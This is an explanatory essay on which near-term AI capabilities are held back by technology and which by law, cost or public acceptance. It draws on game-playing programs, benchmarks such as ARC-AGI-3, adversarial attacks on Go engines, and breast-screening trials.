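# Near-term AI capabilities: which are limited by the technology and which by law or public acceptance

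## How to tell a technical barrier from a legal or social one

Some tasks are still beyond artificial intelligence (AI), or it does them too unreliably for anyone to depend on. It already does other tasks well, but a law, a professional rule or public dislike keeps it out of use. The two situations look the same from the outside because nobody is using the system in either case. But more research can make an unreliable system dependable and will do little to change a statute, so a forecast that confuses the two is likely to be wrong.

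Six capabilities serve as test cases here, a capability being a task that a system can perform under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it:

- Game play is the playing of board, card and video games against people or other programs.
- Perception is the recognition of things in images, sound or other sensor data, such as a tumour in a scan.
- Translation carries text or speech from one language into another.
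- Robot control directs a machine's arms, hands or legs so that it can move about and handle objects.
- Driving means operating a road vehicle with nobody at the wheel.
- Professional judgement covers the decisions for which people pay doctors, lawyers and other trained experts.

"Near-term" means expected in ordinary use by about the end of 2030. Deployment means use outside a test, on real customers, patients, roads or workplaces. Reliability is how often a system succeeds over many attempts in varied conditions, which can be much less often than its best result suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, reports that the best systems of 2025 succeeded half the time on programming tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours. They succeeded four times in five only when the tasks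 were cut to about 25 minutes, and even that rate is probably too low for unsupervised work in many professions.

### What counts as evidence that a system works

The weakest evidence is a demonstration, a single performance that the maker usually picks and describes. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had built a computer operating system from one prompt for $916.92. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. Google did not say how many attempts came before, or what it counted as human help. Simple operating systems are a common student exercise, so plenty of code for them is public, and Google reported no check for copying. It did not release the prompt, the code or the logs. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues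 still thought the run added to the evidence that agents can work for long stretches without getting stuck, which seems fair. A demonstration can show that something is possible, but it leaves out the failed attempts.

A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, counts failures as well as successes and lets researchers compare one system with another. Its scores can mislead if developers trained the system on the test questions, so that it memorized the answers. Most developers neither track nor disclose this, according to Bengio and colleagues. Scores can also mislead if the test doesn't measure the skill people care about. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reply that the exam relies on recalled knowledge,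 where language models are strongest, and measures little of the skill needed to draft a filing or choose a strategy. They think the problem extends beyond the bar exam, because the most important work in a profession is usually the hardest to grade.

An AI tool can score well in its developer's tests and still work poorly in practice. Epic, a maker of medical records software, sold a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that Epic's own testing suggested high accuracy, but in hospitals the program missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already suspected. When researchers limited the program to data from before any treatment or test, it did no better than a coin toss, according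 to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

The next kind of evidence is a controlled comparison with humans. Researchers give the same cases to the system and to professionals, or they compare people who have the system with people who do not. If chance decides who gets it, the study is a randomized trial. These studies provide the human baseline that a benchmark lacks, though the researchers still choose the cases and conditions. Bengio and colleagues report that a system's accuracy on its own does not reliably predict how well a person will do with its help, so the choice of comparison matters. They also cite a study in which experienced programmers thought AI was speeding them up while it slowed them by 19% on complex tasks. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the 19% is out of date, but the gap between the programmers' impression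 and the measured time is a good reason to distrust testimonials.

A field trial tests the system on real cases in the place where people mean to use it, for a limited time and under supervision. MetroHealth, a hospital group in Ohio, ran one with the same sepsis program. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI Beyond the Buzz*, it ran the program in the background for a year with the alerts off, collected the data, and then switched it on in the emergency department only. In AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes*, Yasir Tarabichi, MetroHealth's director of research informatics, objected that the studies critical of the program had tested it apart from the staff who act on its warnings. He pointed to a case in which alerts to pharmacists got patients their antibiotics sooner and improved their outcomes. So a mediocre predictor may help a well-organized team, which a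 field trial can show and a benchmark cannot. But a field trial can miss anything that happens later or elsewhere. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, lists among the added risks of AI tools "performance drift", a change in how well a tool performs after a hospital starts using it.

The best evidence is the record of deployed systems, such as injuries per million miles or missed tumours per thousand scans. Only a long record covers rare events, careless users and bad weather, and someone has to keep it. About 170 hospitals and other providers had adopted Epic's program, but the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* points out that it needed no review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, and that no formal system tracked its performance across sites. Its wide use therefore did not prove that it worked.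 AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality, advises hospitals to measure a tool's performance themselves and compare it with the vendor's figures. Operators also decide where to run their systems and may start with the easy places, so a clean record in one city may not carry over to the next. Ranking evidence from demonstrations up to deployment records is a rule of thumb, and a careful randomized trial is better evidence than an incomplete record.

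### Four barriers and two questions

Suppose a hospital could buy a program that reads scans for tumours, but does not use it. If the program misses too many tumours, the barrier is technical, meaning that the system cannot do the task or fails too often for the purpose. If it finds the tumours but costs the hospital more than it is worth, the barrier is economic. If the law requires a doctor to sign every reading, the barrier is legal, as is any licence or official rule that forbids a use or requires a human to do or approve it. If patients refuse to have a machine read their scans, the barrier is social. Workers, a profession or voters can also create a social barrier.

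Economic barriers are easy to overlook, but they can keep a useful product from finding a buyer. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu explain how this can happen in medicine. Many American hospitals earn a fee for each service, so an AI tool that spares patients some procedures can cost the hospital money. The same tool can bring in money at a hospital whose payment depends on the quality of care. The cost of reorganizing work around a new tool is also an economic barrier, and it often exceeds the price of the tool.

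A barrier is usually technical if it would disappear once the system performed perfectly, and legal or social if it would remain. If people would use the system once lawmakers repealed a rule, the barrier is probably legal.

| Why the hospital does not use the program | If it performed perfectly tomorrow | If lawmakers repealed the rule tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| It misses tumours (technical) | The barrier goes | The program still misses tumours |
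| It costs too much (economic) | The barrier stays, unless better readings are worth the price | Little changes, unless the rule was adding to the cost |
| A doctor must sign each reading (legal) | The rule stands until someone changes it | The hospital uses the program |
| Patients refuse it (social) | Those who feared mistakes come round; those who want a human on principle do not | Patients still refuse |

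A yes to the second question shows only that there is demand. Hospitals could adopt Epic's sepsis program without regulatory approval, and they did, but it worked badly.

The kinds of barrier are also harder to separate in practice than in a table, because one can lead to another. Lawmakers may have required the doctor's signature because programs at the time were unreliable, and the rule can remain for many years after that concern has gone. The rule can also create an economic barrier, since a doctor who must sign for a reading will often want to look at the scan first, which removes most of the saving. Failures also increase distrust. Tarabichi complained that journalists had seized on the bad news about the sepsis program because it confirmed what they already believed about AI in medicine, and a patient who has read such a story may refuse a different and better program. Law can hold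 back the technology itself, too, since limits on sharing health data, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention, deprive developers of data they would need to improve it.

Nobody can run either thought experiment in full, but researchers can approximate both. To see what might happen without the law, they can compare places with different laws or observe a regulatory sandbox, a temporary official exemption that lets a company try a product under supervision. To see what might happen if the technology were perfect, they can ask people whether they would accept a machine that made no mistakes. This evidence is weaker, because people do not always act as they say they would in surveys. In a mixed case, a rough estimate of how much resistance would disappear if the system improved, and how much if the rule were removed, is more useful than a single label, which would hide the split.

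### Why capable systems may spread slowly

The most influential account of the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it is an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who were at Princeton University when they wrote it. They split technical change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows, and it may require new ways of organizing firms, new habits and new laws. For the scan program, invention would be a better method of image recognition, and innovation would be a product that hospitals can buy. Adoption would happen when one hospital bought it, and diffusion when radiology departments everywhere had rearranged their work around it. In slides for a World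 Bank conference, Narayanan matches the stages to measures. Benchmarks measure methods, so a rising score shows progress only in the first stage. Products are assessed through studies of how much they help their users, early adoption through surveys, and the later adaptation through economic statistics.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress is slow where safety is at stake because developers cannot let a system learn by freely making harmful mistakes. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any human at chess in hours by playing against itself, while driverless cars needed two decades because each round of learning on real roads had to stay small enough to be safe. Complex models are also hard to test for every situation they will meet, as Epic's customers found out, and regulators such as the FDA enforce caution. As evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor cite their earlier list of about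 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still used simple statistical methods that are decades old. They add that organizations change slowly even when safety is not a concern. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it.

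Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project expect AI to transform the world within about a decade. Their paper, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption and the most careful ones hardly matter. Doctors and lawyers took up chatbots on their own, often bypassing their institutions, without the committee, contract and training course that a sepsis program needs. One study found 76% of doctors using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The group also cares most about adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, and laboratories face little regulation. Driverless cars have needed long training, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the slowness may come from how inefficiently present systems learn, which could change.

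The point about the 50 prediction programs is a good one, because they predate chatbots and cannot show how fast a general tool spreads. The evidence on doctors is less clear. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that millions of people can have access to a tool without using it for anything important. Less than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its more powerful "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after release. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of doctors used AI, but that included having it type up dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The 12% and the 76% come from different surveys that asked about different things, and neither measures whether patients did better.

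A later critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), disputes the comparison with electricity, arguing that AI is more like search engines and smartphones, which took off in years. It also argues that slow adoption reflects the institutions adopting a technology rather than the technology itself, which is the distinction between a technical barrier and the other three. But it grants that anyone asking only whether the labour market will be unrecognizable by 2035 should side more with Narayanan and Kapoor, a large concession if the horizon is 2030. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman suggests that a flexible enough AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas earlier machines forced people to rearrange the job around them. He also suggests that firms that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, might beat those that wait.

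The adoption figures so far favour the slow view but don't settle it. The Deccan Herald reports in *AI adoption* that 38% of US employees told Gallup in the last quarter of 2025 that their workplace had brought in AI, almost the same as the quarter before, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called the technology's spread "sort of surprisingly slow". One flat quarter is weak evidence of a plateau. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Lee Vinsel (2026) finds the pattern unsurprising, because most people wait until a new tool is clearly useful and easy to learn. That kind of waiting is hardly a barrier, since nobody is objecting to the technology and the waiting tends to end by itself.

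Meanwhile, the slow camp has changed its emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and see organizations and rules as the bottleneck. Their examples of harmful attachment to the status quo include bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to driverless cars that are safer than human drivers. In the 2025 essay, driverless cars had illustrated how safety slows a technology down. Within nineteen months, the same example had gone from illustrating a technical barrier to illustrating a social and legal one.

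Bengio and colleagues report that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release. Medical systems that match human diagnosticians in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and doctor training, so this figure combines a legal delay with an organizational one. At that rate, a system that reached the human level in research in 2026 would come into wide use between 2029 and 2031, at the edge of the near term. Experts in a forecasting survey expected driverless cars to still be limited in 2030 and attributed this to culture, infrastructure and regulators. Some researchers expect such lags to shrink because firms will hurry to adopt AI once they see rivals gain from it, while others think organizations and regulators need years to adapt however good the technology becomes.

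## Game play: matches against human experts

Game play faces almost none of these delays. A chess program, or engine, needs no regulator's approval, and one that runs on a phone can beat the world champion. Games also produce unusually clear evidence, because the rules are fixed, a computer can simulate the game exactly, and nobody has to grade the result. A program can practise for as long as its makers will pay for the computing, and then play the best humans directly.

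### How programs learn by playing themselves

Most of the strongest recent programs learn through self-play. In its simplest form the method has four steps:

1. A neural network starts with nothing but the rules. For any position it produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win, and at first both are close to random.
2. The network plays a whole game against a copy of itself, picking moves according to those probabilities.
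3. The training software then adjusts the network. The winner's moves become a little more likely, the loser's a little less, and the estimates move towards the actual result.
4. The adjusted network takes over both sides, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times.

A program that learns by playing against itself always faces an opponent of equal strength, so the games stay close and it keeps learning from them. The method needs no records of human games. During a real match, most programs also use search, playing out several candidate moves in simulation and favouring those that lead to good positions.

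All this depends on fast simulation. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a simulator that runs over 40 million frames of a strategy game per second on one graphics chip. Robots cannot practise nearly that fast, which is one reason skill in games has not carried over to physical tasks.

### What a rating measures

Chess organisations rate players with a formula devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

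E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb - Ra)/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts one half. Equal ratings give 0.5. If A is 800 points ahead, the exponent is -800/400 = -2, so E = 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. A should score 99 points in 100 games. After each game a player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the difference between the actual score and the expected one.

Computer rating lists put the best chess engines at around 3,600, while the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The engines are certainly stronger, but the difference between these ratings does not measure by how much, because they come from different scales. The rating formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating would leave every prediction about games between engines unchanged. Putting engines and humans on the same scale would require regular games between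 them, and top players almost never play rated games against engines.

The formula also works in reverse, converting the score of a single match into a gap in points, which helps in comparing the results below.

### From Deep Blue to Stratego

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in 1997. It combined fast search with rules for judging positions that its makers had largely written by hand. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, 4–1 in 2016, years earlier than many experts had expected. Libratus beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player game in 2019. That year AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players at the video game StarCraft II, though it did not clearly surpass the very best.

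Programs took longer to match human experts at Stratego. The game resembles chess, but each player arranges 40 pieces whose identities stay hidden from the opponent until they battle. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em, so the methods that worked for poker required far too much computation. Hidden information also makes it harder for a program to learn by playing against itself. The value of a bluff depends on how often the player bluffs in other situations, and two copies of a program can cycle through strategies as each adapts to the other's latest habit.

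Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, overcame both problems with a program named Ataraxos. Early in training they combined large adjustments with a strong stabilizing penalty, then reduced both together, which damped the circling. A second network learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples these predictions and plays out its candidate moves on each.

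Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, who was paid $1,000 plus $100 for each game he won. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, an 85% score that corresponds to a gap of about 300 Elo points. Between equal players, the chance that a given side wins at least 15 of 16 decisive games is about 1 in 3,900. That figure holds only if the games are independent. These were not, because Niemeijer could change his strategy between games while Ataraxos did not adapt to him, which if anything favoured Niemeijer. Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars, whereas an earlier industrial effort had spent millions on computing and humans were still ahead.

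Other recent programs also need little computing power. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, the first superhuman player of Fog of War chess, in which much of the opponent's position is hidden. It runs on ordinary consumer hardware and uses Stockfish, a standard chess engine, to evaluate positions. Straka and colleagues trained their program for Generals.io, an online strategy game, for seven days on four graphics chips. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18, leads of roughly 180 and 100 Elo points, so a program can be called "superhuman" with a fairly modest lead.

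A program's wins can overstate its skill if it has access to information that a human player would not. *AlphaDefect* (2026) reports expert-level play at the card game Slay the Spire 2. Its developers checked whether the program's search was using hidden information, and found and closed one leak. They also tested a version that could see the true future. On 618 late-game positions, it won only 2.8 points more than the version that could not, with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 5.5.

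### General-purpose models in unfamiliar games

Developers built each of those programs for one game. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a general-purpose model can work out a game it has never seen. It has 135 small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls and the goal. *Schema* (2026) gives the split as 25 public games, 55 that the organisers use for their own tests and 55 for a competition.

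The score rewards efficient play. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a model that needs ten times as many actions as the human reference player gets 1% for the level. At launch, people had solved all 135 games, and no leading model scored above 0.37%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that, in a closely related run, the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

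The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* with the newer models' standard scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

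| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI had already found the same effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level under the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. A low score under one harness is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do the task. But cheaper models are still far behind, with ARC Prize listing Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and Grok 4.7 at 10.1%.

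GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The human testers cost ARC Prize about $13 per attempted game plus $5 for each one they completed, so the model cost around 19 times as much as a tester who completed the game. That difference would be an economic barrier if there were demand for the service.

It is unclear how much of the rise from under 1% reflects a general ability to learn new games. Some of the early difficulty lay in reading the screen. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games as closely as possible in text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose preview version had scored under 1% on the originals, cleared every level. The scoring has also become more lenient. At launch the reference was the second-best of ten first-time players, and ARC Prize now describes it as the median of those who finished the level. This change can explain at most a small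 part of the increase.

Training aimed at this kind of puzzle is a more serious possibility. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than its predecessor on a Witness game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. But that result is for a July model, and GPT-6 Astra earned its score on private games, so it had to work out rules it had not seen. ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic and have definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

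Long commercial video games make more impressive demonstrations but provide weaker evidence. GPT-6 Astra finished the 3D puzzle game Portal in about 24 hours, at a list price of $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The game paused while the model computed its next move, and the enthusiast who ran the experiment said it should not count as a benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone. But in a rerun that the blogger qingze reported in *The Brave Wanderer*, the model wrote down an item's name 141 turns before the game had shown it. The blogger attributes half of the model's fluency to memorized walkthroughs.

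Outside help is another complication. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) describes a small decision program that finished the game in under a week, but Claude Opus 5 had helped it when it got stuck.

### Odd strategies that beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and plays far above human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It won more than 97% of games, though it did not play Go well. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group. KataGo misjudged the ring's safety until the adversary captured it. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training,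 and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

By the Elo formula, a 97% score would put the adversary some 600 points above KataGo, which is absurd as a measure of how well it plays. The adversary was good at exploiting one kind of mistake and played poorly otherwise. Elo ratings express strength as a single number, which implies that a player who beats a champion should also beat the champion's weaker opponents.

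*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, starts a small share of self-play games from positions that feature the ring. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but the researchers then retrained that adversary with 8% of the computing used for the defence, and it won 92% of games. A later version of KataGo, with more of this training, still lost 56% of games to a new adversary even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move, although about 64 are enough for superhuman play.

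Their second defence was an arms race of nine rounds, in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a newly trained attacker using under 5% of the defender's computing won 81% of games against it at a moderate search setting. For the third defence they replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, and the ring attack worked on that too. This left self-play as a likely cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never see the positions that would expose its weakness.

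The defences stopped the known attacks, and more search made some of the new ones less effective. But Tseng and colleagues found that small variations in the ring, which humans handle easily, still defeated the defended programs. An excellent average result is therefore weak evidence of reliability when someone is looking for the worst case, though it is better evidence where nobody gains from making the system fail. Ataraxos has passed a harder test than most programs, because Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, but a program trained on thousands of games against it would look for them much more thoroughly than one person can.

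### Bans on engines

Very few laws restrict game-playing programs. Nobody needs a licence to publish or use a chess engine, and players at every level study with them. Most restrictions come from the people who run competitions. The International Chess Federation forbids players to take outside advice during a game and bars unapproved electronic devices from the playing venue. Online chess sites close the accounts of members who cheat with engines. Poker sites ban bots and software that recommends a play during the hand, and can confiscate the winnings. These private rules are social barriers, although the law can add to them when money is at stake. In Britain, for example, cheating at gambling is a crime, including when it is done with software.

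The bans exist because the programs are strong. Organisers used to let weaker programs compete. In 1988 Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, shared first place with the grandmaster Tony Miles at an open tournament in California. Better performance might win over some patients who distrust a scan-reading program, but it gives tournament organisers more reason to exclude a chess engine, because people enter a tournament to find out which human plays best. Players are happy to face machines in demonstration games. At the 2025 Stratego world championship, according to Sokota and colleagues, attendees played 40 such games against Ataraxos and won two.

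## Perception: benchmark scores, screening trials and limits on use

Perception is harder to test than game play. A chess program receives the exact position of every piece, while a program that looks for tumours receives an image that depends on the scanner, its settings and the patient as well as on the disease. The program also has to learn from real images that experts have labelled, because nobody can simulate patients the way a computer simulates chess. Perception is also subject to far more law, since a program that reads scans is a medical device, and a camera that recognizes faces in the street collects personal data about everyone who walks past.

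### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to a category, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". A neural network takes in the image as a grid of numbers and converts it to a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of cancer. During training, software compares each score with the experts' label and calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If a scan shows cancer, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of -ln(0.9), or about 0.11, while a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.30. The software then adjusts the network slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over many thousands of images.

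The hospital still has to choose a threshold, the score above which it calls a patient back. Three measures describe how well the program does at that threshold:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the program flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have the disease.

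Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy people, so high sensitivity alone doesn't show that a program is good at telling them apart. To compare programs regardless of threshold, researchers often use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen scan with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

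Positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose 8 in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, and the program has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5%. It flags about 6 of the 8, along with about 15 of the other 992, so only about 30% of the women it flags have cancer. If the disease were half as common, the figure would drop to about 18% with no change in the program.

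### Why scores fall in a new hospital

Researchers test a classifier on images that they kept out of its training, but those images often come from the same hospitals and machines as the training images. A good score then shows that the classifier will do well on similar images, but it is weak evidence about other hospitals, because the classifier learns any pattern that separates the labels, even one unrelated to disease. If the sickest patients in the training set had their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, the classifier could do quite well just by recognizing the machine. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* mentions a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because of the bright streaks they make in the image, and reports that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on another hospital's data. Among the models from 2024 whose developers reported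 the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first ran Google's breast-screening program on old mammograms from 115,973 women in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The program found more cancers than the first human reader did, with nearly the same specificity. But it flagged 10.9% of women when the images came from a newer scanner, compared with 6.3% for an older scanner by the same manufacturer.

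The team then ran the program on new patients at 12 London sites without letting it affect anyone's care. It flagged 11.3% of women at one of the two screening services that ran the sites and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers had recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUC was still 0.98, so the program ranked the scans as well as before, but the team had set the threshold with images from around 2016, and it no longer suited the scores the program gave in 2023. After about two weeks the team made the threshold stricter. The rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, but the second was still nearly twice the human rate and well above the team's target.

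That kind of failure is fairly easy to fix but harder to notice, because it takes years to learn which women had cancer. Kelly and colleagues had to go by the recall rate in the meantime. A drop in the AUC is more serious, since no threshold can correct a poor ranking. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* puts the average AUC across studies at 0.89 but estimates that a new screening programme could get anything from 0.73 to 0.96. Retraining on data from local patients can help. SimonMed (2026), an American imaging company, says this raised a chest X-ray model's sensitivity to lung nodules from 62.6% to 80.8%, with a modest loss of specificity.

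### What frontier models still fail to see

Most medical classifiers do one job, but general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra accept almost any question about an image. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on 34 visual abilities, and GPT-6 Astra did best on most. The table compares its scores on five of these abilities with those of people and the best specialized or earlier model, where figures exist.

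| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | Specialized or earlier model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 98.1 | – | 98.0 |
| Judging positions in a flat image | 96.0 | – | 95.8 |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | – | 94.0 |
| Recognizing what is shown | 77.0 | 61.1 | 98.9 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 57.1 | 82.0 |

In pathology, the models could often find a cell nucleus and trace its outline but could not identify its type. Rasheed and colleagues also found large gaps in performance on tasks that required exact answers, such as estimating the distance to an object or restoring a damaged photograph.

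Tests designed to find the models' weak points produce much lower scores. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions for *HumanSightBench* that ordinary people find easy, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. They included a question only if three people had answered it correctly. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65.6%, even though a question counted as solved if any one of three attempts was right. It scored 27.5% on counting, against 82.7% in the tests that Rasheed and colleagues used. Much of that difference probably comes from the choice of questions, because Su and colleagues removed those that models already answered reliably. The 27.5% therefore shows that there are many everyday pictures on which people count correctly and the model doesn't, but it doesn't measure how often the model miscounts in ordinary use.

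Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failures by 24 models. In still images, two thirds of the failures came from misreading something plainly visible, such as which way an object faced, or from assuming that objects overlapping in the picture were lined up in space. When five or more models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. So a second model is a poor check on the first, unlike a second radiologist, who often catches what a colleague missed.

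These results may date quickly. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested six models on tasks that require looking back and forth across an image. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% of the tasks, and people solved 96.1%. But ARC-AGI-3 went from almost unsolved to almost fully solved within six months, and none of these results include the models released in November.

### Trials in breast screening

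Radiologists had reason to be wary of AI in mammography. American clinics adopted an earlier generation of detection software after the FDA approved it in 1998 and Medicare, the public insurance for older people, began paying extra for its use. By 2010 clinics were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. Mousa recounts that in a study of 43 clinics, those that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while specialists who read the same films without prompts found 68%. Doctors apparently took the absence of a prompt to mean that a film was clean.

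The best evidence on the newer software is a Swedish randomized trial called MASAI. Researchers assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard European practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked on the image. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that radiologists found cancer in 338 women in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000) and 262 in the other (5.0 per 1,000), or 29% more with AI. In an earlier interim analysis, the AI group needed 44% less reading work.

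The main question was how many cancers would appear between screenings, since these are often aggressive and some are visible in hindsight on the earlier scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it over two years. ecancer reported this as a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had decided beforehand that AI screening would count as no worse if the upper end of that interval stayed below 20% more, which it narrowly did. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

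The gain in sensitivity may overstate the benefit, because finding a harmless cancer raises measured sensitivity just as much as finding a deadly one. The women were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers, yet over the screening and the next two years doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the extra 65 may be due to chance. Others are probably cancers that will turn up later in the control group, and a few may be slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* treats the benefit as real, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds will provide better evidence, since the AI group should then have fewer cancers if the software found them early.

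Sensitivity figures from different studies are also hard to compare. Kelly and colleagues found that the Google program's sensitivity was 54% when they counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, including those found at the next screening, and 91% when they counted only the cancers found at the original screening.

Results outside Sweden are similar. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study of 463,094 women, found that radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. Of the women called back, 17.9% had cancer when radiologists used AI, compared with 14.9% when they did not. AI use was not randomly assigned, so differences between the clinics or the women may explain part of the gain.

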